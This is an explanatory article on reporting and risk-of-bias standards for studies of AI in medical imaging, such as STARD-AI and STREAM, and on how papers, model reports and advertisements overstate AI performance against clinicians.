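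*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) warns that reviewers often confuse complete reporting with low risk of bias. How fully a study is reported doesn't show how well it was designed. Even specialists mix the two up. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 AI guidelines for healthcare, lists PROBAST+AI, a risk-of-bias tool, as a reporting guideline.

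### How experts agreed on STARD-AI

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies of AI systems, which measure how well a system detects a disease or other condition. It extends STARD 2015, a 30-item checklist for studies of any diagnostic test.

Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021) describe their method in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*. In early 2020 they searched the literature and asked 80 experts what to add or change, which produced more than 2,500 responses. They also held a focus group with patients and members of the public. A panel then rated each proposed item from 1 (very important) to 5 (not at all important). An item went to a final meeting if at least 75 percent of the panel rated it 1 or 2, and was dropped if at least 75 percent rated it 4 or 5. Panel members rated the undecided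 items again after seeing the group's average score.

Kachmar and colleagues report that more than 240 people eventually took part in developing the STARD-AI guideline. The organisers had expected to publish it in 2021, but it appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to the entry in the EQUATOR Network's library of reporting guidelines, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025).

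Some STARD-AI organisers worked for Google Health and DeepMind, which develop the kind of software the guideline covers. Vinay and colleagues gave the guideline 99 or 100 percent on five aspects of quality, including the rigour of its development, but 67 percent on editorial independence. The lower score concerns how the organisers handled funding and competing interests, and isn't evidence that the companies weakened the checklist.

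### What researchers have to disclose under STARD-AI

The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist has 40 items, some with several parts. For data sources, researchers state where the data came from and whether they were collected specifically for the study. They describe who labelled the data and how experienced the labellers were. They also name the make and model of the recording devices, so a hospital with newer scanners can check whether the test included any like its own.

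Researchers have to report the eligibility criteria, where and when they found the patients, and whether they took every eligible patient in turn, a random sample, or whoever was convenient. They also have to report how severe the disease was, what other conditions the patients without it had, and whether the disease was as common in the study as it would be where doctors will use the software. A test set in which half the patients are ill is allowed if the researchers disclose it.

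Researchers also define the reference standard, justify choosing it over any alternatives, and state whether the people who applied it knew the software's result. People who knew the result may have leaned towards agreeing with it.

Researchers have to report the software's threshold, why they chose it, and whether they fixed it in advance or chose it while exploring the data. Choosing it during exploration risks fitting it to the test cases.

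A study with external data has to explain how those data differ from the development data, because "external" may mean a hospital across the street with the same scanners or one on another continent.

The requirement on subgroups is weaker. Researchers must report the patients' characteristics in each dataset, but must describe analyses of bias and fairness only "if undertaken". A team that never checked whether its software works equally well for men and women can still comply with the item.

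Researchers also have to explain how they handled unclear results, such as photographs the software couldn't grade, and publish a table of the software's results against the reference standard. Readers can then recalculate the sensitivity and specificity. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review, found that many studies gave too few figures to reconstruct such a table.

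STARD-AI has no item specifically about the people an AI is compared with, which is a significant gap for claims that AI outperforms them. Researchers can treat the doctors' readings as a second test and describe it just as fully, but they could also fill in every item on the checklist while calling the doctors only "radiologists" and not mentioning that they were trainees.

### Guidelines for other kinds of study

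The details a study has to report depend on the kind of study. A trial report, for instance, has to explain how staff used the software, a question that doesn't arise when researchers run it on stored images. The table is based partly on *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a guide to choosing among the guidelines.

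| | Kind of study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting guidelines** | | |
| STARD-AI | Measures how accurately AI detects a condition | Running software on stored mammograms |
| TRIPOD+AI | Develops or tests a model that estimates a person's chance of having or getting a condition | Estimating a woman's risk of breast cancer over five years |
| DECIDE-AI | Tries an AI system on a small scale in real care | A few radiologists using new software for the first time |
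| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial of care that involves AI | The MASAI trial |
| **Risk-of-bias tools** | | |
| PROBAST+AI | The same kind of study as TRIPOD+AI | Checking whether test data leaked into training |
| QUADAS-3 | Measures the accuracy of a diagnostic test | Checking whether the choice of patients flattered the software |

Reviewers apply QUADAS-3, published in 2026, to individual accuracy figures rather than whole studies. For example, a reviewer could find one of the 2024 prostate study's two comparisons with radiologists sound and the other doubtful.

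Kachmar and colleagues describe an additional tool, QUADAS-C, for studies that compare software directly with clinicians. Its questions include whether the two judged either the same patients or randomly assigned ones, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the results of the other.

### STREAM: describing the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the items on human baselines that STARD-AI lacks. It was written in consultation with 23 experts, for companies that test whether their AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but these items would suit a test of perception just as well. Each item has a minimum requirement and a fuller one that earns full credit.

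| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Human score | A suitable summary, such as the average | Its uncertainty, and any differences between the people's test and the AI's |
| Test conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | How the researchers motivated people, and how long a typical question took |
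| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the AI's score | Details supporting the reason, and the weaknesses of the alternative |

These items overlap with the HumanVQA recommendations on viewing conditions but also cover participants' motivation. Bored or rushed participants produce a low human score, which exaggerates a model's danger in a weapons test and a product's quality in an advertisement for medical software.

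*STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts two main reasons for having no human baseline. Testing people may be infeasible because of cost, the law or safety risks, or it may be uninformative, for instance because weaker models already score far above experts. The second reason could let developers skip a baseline that is still needed. After 2015, a developer could have used it to argue that ImageNet no longer needed a human baseline, but well-prepared people later beat the best model on new photographs.

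### How three model reports measured up

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows what the companies chose to disclose, not whether they broke a rule. Reed and colleagues discussed every judgement as a group and sent their findings to the companies for comment.

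The Gemini report was the worst of the three at disclosing human baselines. All three companies had used versions of the same test of practical virology, and the OpenAI and Anthropic reports gave the human experts' score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model had improved but not how it compared with a specialist.

When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three. The conditions of the virology test favoured Gemini, which had to pick only one option, whereas the experts had to identify every correct one. Studies need to disclose such differences in test conditions, as Reed and colleagues do.

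The format can also hide differences between models. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent in the easier format, but in the harder one o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

No company's report was best in every respect. Of the three, only the Gemini report included confidence intervals for the virology test. Across all 23 STREAM items, including those unrelated to human baselines, at least one report met 16 in part or in full. Individual tests met fewer items. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable items at least in part, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so they probably make the industry's reporting at that time look better than it was. They are weak evidence about the companies' reports today.

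### How often papers claim too much

Comparisons between AI and clinicians show most clearly why such standards are needed. Kachmar and colleagues cite a review of 82 studies that compared deep learning with health professionals on medical images. Only 25 reported external validation, and only 14 of those tested the software and the professionals on the same external sample. Another review found two randomised trials and 81 other comparisons. Most of the 81 had a high risk of bias, and the reviewers found that abstracts overstated the evidence.

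Researchers also overstate how much a new AI method improves on earlier ones. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 medical imaging conference, 126 on classification, such as deciding whether an image shows disease, and 221 on segmentation, or outlining an organ or tumour. More than 80 percent claimed that the new method outperformed others, but only 13 percent of the classification papers and 10 percent of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance.

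The researchers estimated the probability that each winning method was not really better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5 percent in 86 percent of the classification papers and 53 percent of the segmentation papers. It was above 30 percent in 58 percent of the classification papers and 25 percent of the segmentation papers.

In 86 percent of the papers, the risk of a false claim was higher than the usual limit, but this doesn't mean that 86 percent of the claims were false. The typical classification paper had 500 test images and reported an accuracy gain of one percentage point, or five images. Suppose the two methods disagree on 45 images, with the new one right on 25 and the old one on 20. If neither method was favoured beforehand, there is about a 23 percent chance that the new one is no better. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the chance falls to about 2 percent.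 Christodoulou and colleagues likewise calculate that confirming a one-point gain takes a test set at least eight times the usual size.

They didn't have the papers' raw results, so they estimated from other datasets how often two methods are right on the same images. Their conclusion held when they varied this estimate, but the probability for any single paper is rough.

A larger test set doesn't help if a high average comes from a few unusual tests. Oh (2026) argues in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* that a top average score shows only that a model ranks first on average. Suppose system A scores 80, 81, 79, 82 and 98 on five tests, and system B scores 82, 83, 81, 84 and 80. A has the higher average, 84 to 82, but scores lower than B on four of the five tests. Without the last test, B would lead by two points on average.

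Oh applied three checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards:

1. **Size.** The average gap, divided by the standard deviation of the gaps on individual tests, should be above 0.2.
2. **Consistency.** The model with the higher average should win on more than 60 percent of the tests.
3. **Stability.** It should take the removal of more than 20 percent of the tests to reverse the ranking.

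System A narrowly passes the first check, at 0.22, and fails the other two. On the real leaderboards, just over half of the winners failed at least one check. The rate was 46 percent on a speech recognition leaderboard and 42 percent on one for vision-language models. The speech leaderboard had only eight datasets, and a standard significance test found a difference in only 9 percent of its pairs.

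A top-ranked model that fails a check may still be the better choice for someone who cares only about the average score. Oh accepts this, but wants researchers to write "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state-of-the-art", and to report how often the model won. The same advice applies to comparisons with people. The best model on GestaltBench beat people on one type of question and lost badly on another, and an average score would not show this.

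### Rewriting a claim

In this invented example, a company advertises, "Our AI is better than dermatologists at detecting melanoma." The table lists what the company would have to add to this claim.

| Missing detail | What the company discloses | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 | STARD-AI |
| Task | Deciding from one photograph of a mole whether the patient needs a biopsy | STARD-AI |
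| Patients | 2,000 consecutive adults referred to four clinics in Spain and Portugal in 2025, of whom 200 had melanoma | STARD-AI |
| External testing | None of the clinics supplied training data | STARD-AI |
| Reference standard | Biopsy, or a year of follow-up if the mole stayed in place | STARD-AI |
| Threshold | Fixed before the test | STARD-AI |
| Unreadable photographs | 60, all counted as "needs a biopsy" | STARD-AI |
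| Subgroups | Only nine of the melanomas were in patients with dark skin | STARD-AI |
| Dermatologists | 15 specialists with at least five years' experience, recruited through professional societies | STREAM |
| Test conditions | Each photograph went to one dermatologist, chosen at random, who had no time limit and no patient history | STREAM |
| Scores | Sensitivity and specificity for both sides, with confidence intervals | Both |

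The company can now write:

"Version 3.2 of our software found 88 percent of 200 melanomas in photographs, and 15 dermatologists found 80 percent (difference 8 points, 95 percent confidence interval 1 to 15). Specificity was 80 percent for the software and 81 percent for the dermatologists (difference -1 point, interval -4 to 2). The photographs came from 2,000 consecutive patients at four clinics in Spain and Portugal that had supplied no training data. Biopsy or a year of follow-up showed who had melanoma, and we fixed the threshold in advance. The dermatologists could not examine the patients or read their histories. We had too few patients with dark skin to measure how well the software works for them."

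The new version supports a narrower claim. The test doesn't show that the software would outperform dermatologists in a clinic, where they normally examine the patient. Readers can also work out that, among the 2,000 patients, the software would find 16 more melanomas and recommend 18 more unnecessary biopsies.

An advertisement or headline has no room for all this, but it can state the most important limits, as in "AI finds more melanomas than dermatologists do in photographs from four clinics."

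### Objections to the standards

Vinay and colleagues point out that STARD-AI may put researchers off because it has ten more items than STARD 2015. But most items need only a sentence or two, and researchers can put the details in an appendix. A separate checklist for abstracts has 11 items, which have been shown to fit within the usual 200 to 300 words.

A more serious problem is that researchers can ignore the guidelines. In *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) checked 51 abstracts from two 2019 conferences against the 11 items for abstracts. The average abstract covered 5.8 items, and none covered more than nine. All 51 gave a measure of accuracy, but only eight gave its uncertainty, nine properly described who was eligible and where the data came from, and none gave a registration number.

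Neither conference had adopted the checklist, so these figures show what researchers report when they aren't asked to follow it. McGenity and colleagues cite a 2014 review that found a small improvement in the reporting of diagnostic studies after the original STARD appeared. A later study found better reporting in radiology journals that had adopted STARD, but the journals may have differed in other ways, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference.

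A study's claim to have followed a reporting guideline is also weak evidence that it did. Kachmar and colleagues report that papers often claimed to follow CLAIM, an older checklist for AI in medical imaging, without supplying a completed form. One team did fill in the *STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for a study of sound recordings, but left nine of its 48 lines blank, including those for the planned sample size, fairness, funding and access to the data. Some of these details may appear elsewhere, but a journal editor can at least see from the form what to ask about.

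Some researchers may not know about the new guidelines. In October 2026, more than a year after STARD-AI came out, the overview *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* still described it as under development.

AI models also change faster than guidelines do. STARD-AI took more than five years from the first literature search to publication, and the software in a study may be out of date by the time the paper appears. But most of the items concern patients, reference standards and thresholds, which are relevant to any version of the software. Rapid change is a reason to report the exact version. For general-purpose models, Kachmar and colleagues recommend giving the model's identifier, the date of access, the prompts and settings, the number of repeat runs, and the rule for turning an answer into a diagnosis.

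Even with good reporting standards, a company may change a model that it runs on its own servers without telling users. Outside researchers also usually can't find out whether the test cases were in the model's training data, so they can only report that they don't know.

Full reporting can't fix a weak design. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* states that the study adheres to the core principles of STARD-AI, but the study had only 25 patients with each of two types of liver cancer. If a model correctly identified 23 of 25 patients with one type, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 75 to 98 percent. The groups were also equal in size, whereas in a clinic one of the two cancers is much more common. Readers can see both problems because the paper reports the group sizes.

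Risk-of-bias tools are meant to catch such weaknesses, but reviewers apply them differently. According to Kachmar and colleagues, one review of AI for detecting tooth decay rated 11 of 42 studies as low-risk in every respect, while another, using a modified version of the tool, rated 19 of 23 as low-risk. The reviews covered different studies, so the reviewers' standards may explain only part of the difference. A third dental review reported using QUADAS-AI, but Kachmar and colleagues could find no finished version of that tool as of September 2026.

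These objections are reasons to combine the standards with other checks. Oh suggests that reviewers also check whether a paper's wording matches its own statistics, which requires no new experiments. Oh wants journals and conferences to apply this rule to everyone, because an author who volunteers a modest claim competes with others who don't.

### What regulators require

Regulators require less published evidence than the guidelines might suggest. In the United States, many makers of AI medical devices get FDA clearance by showing that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They don't have to show that the new product outperforms doctors or publish a study that follows STARD-AI. The FDA's 2022 guidance on testing is not binding.

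Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. With so few devices tested, clearance alone is poor evidence that a device improves patients' health. However, such a search can miss trials that don't name the product, and a device can be accurate without such a trial.

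The European Union's AI Act requires the instructions for use of any system it classes as high-risk to state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. For medical devices, these duties will apply from August 2027 at the earliest.

Advertising law covers the claim itself, as in the FTC's case against IntelliVision, but the FTC acted only after the advertisements had appeared.
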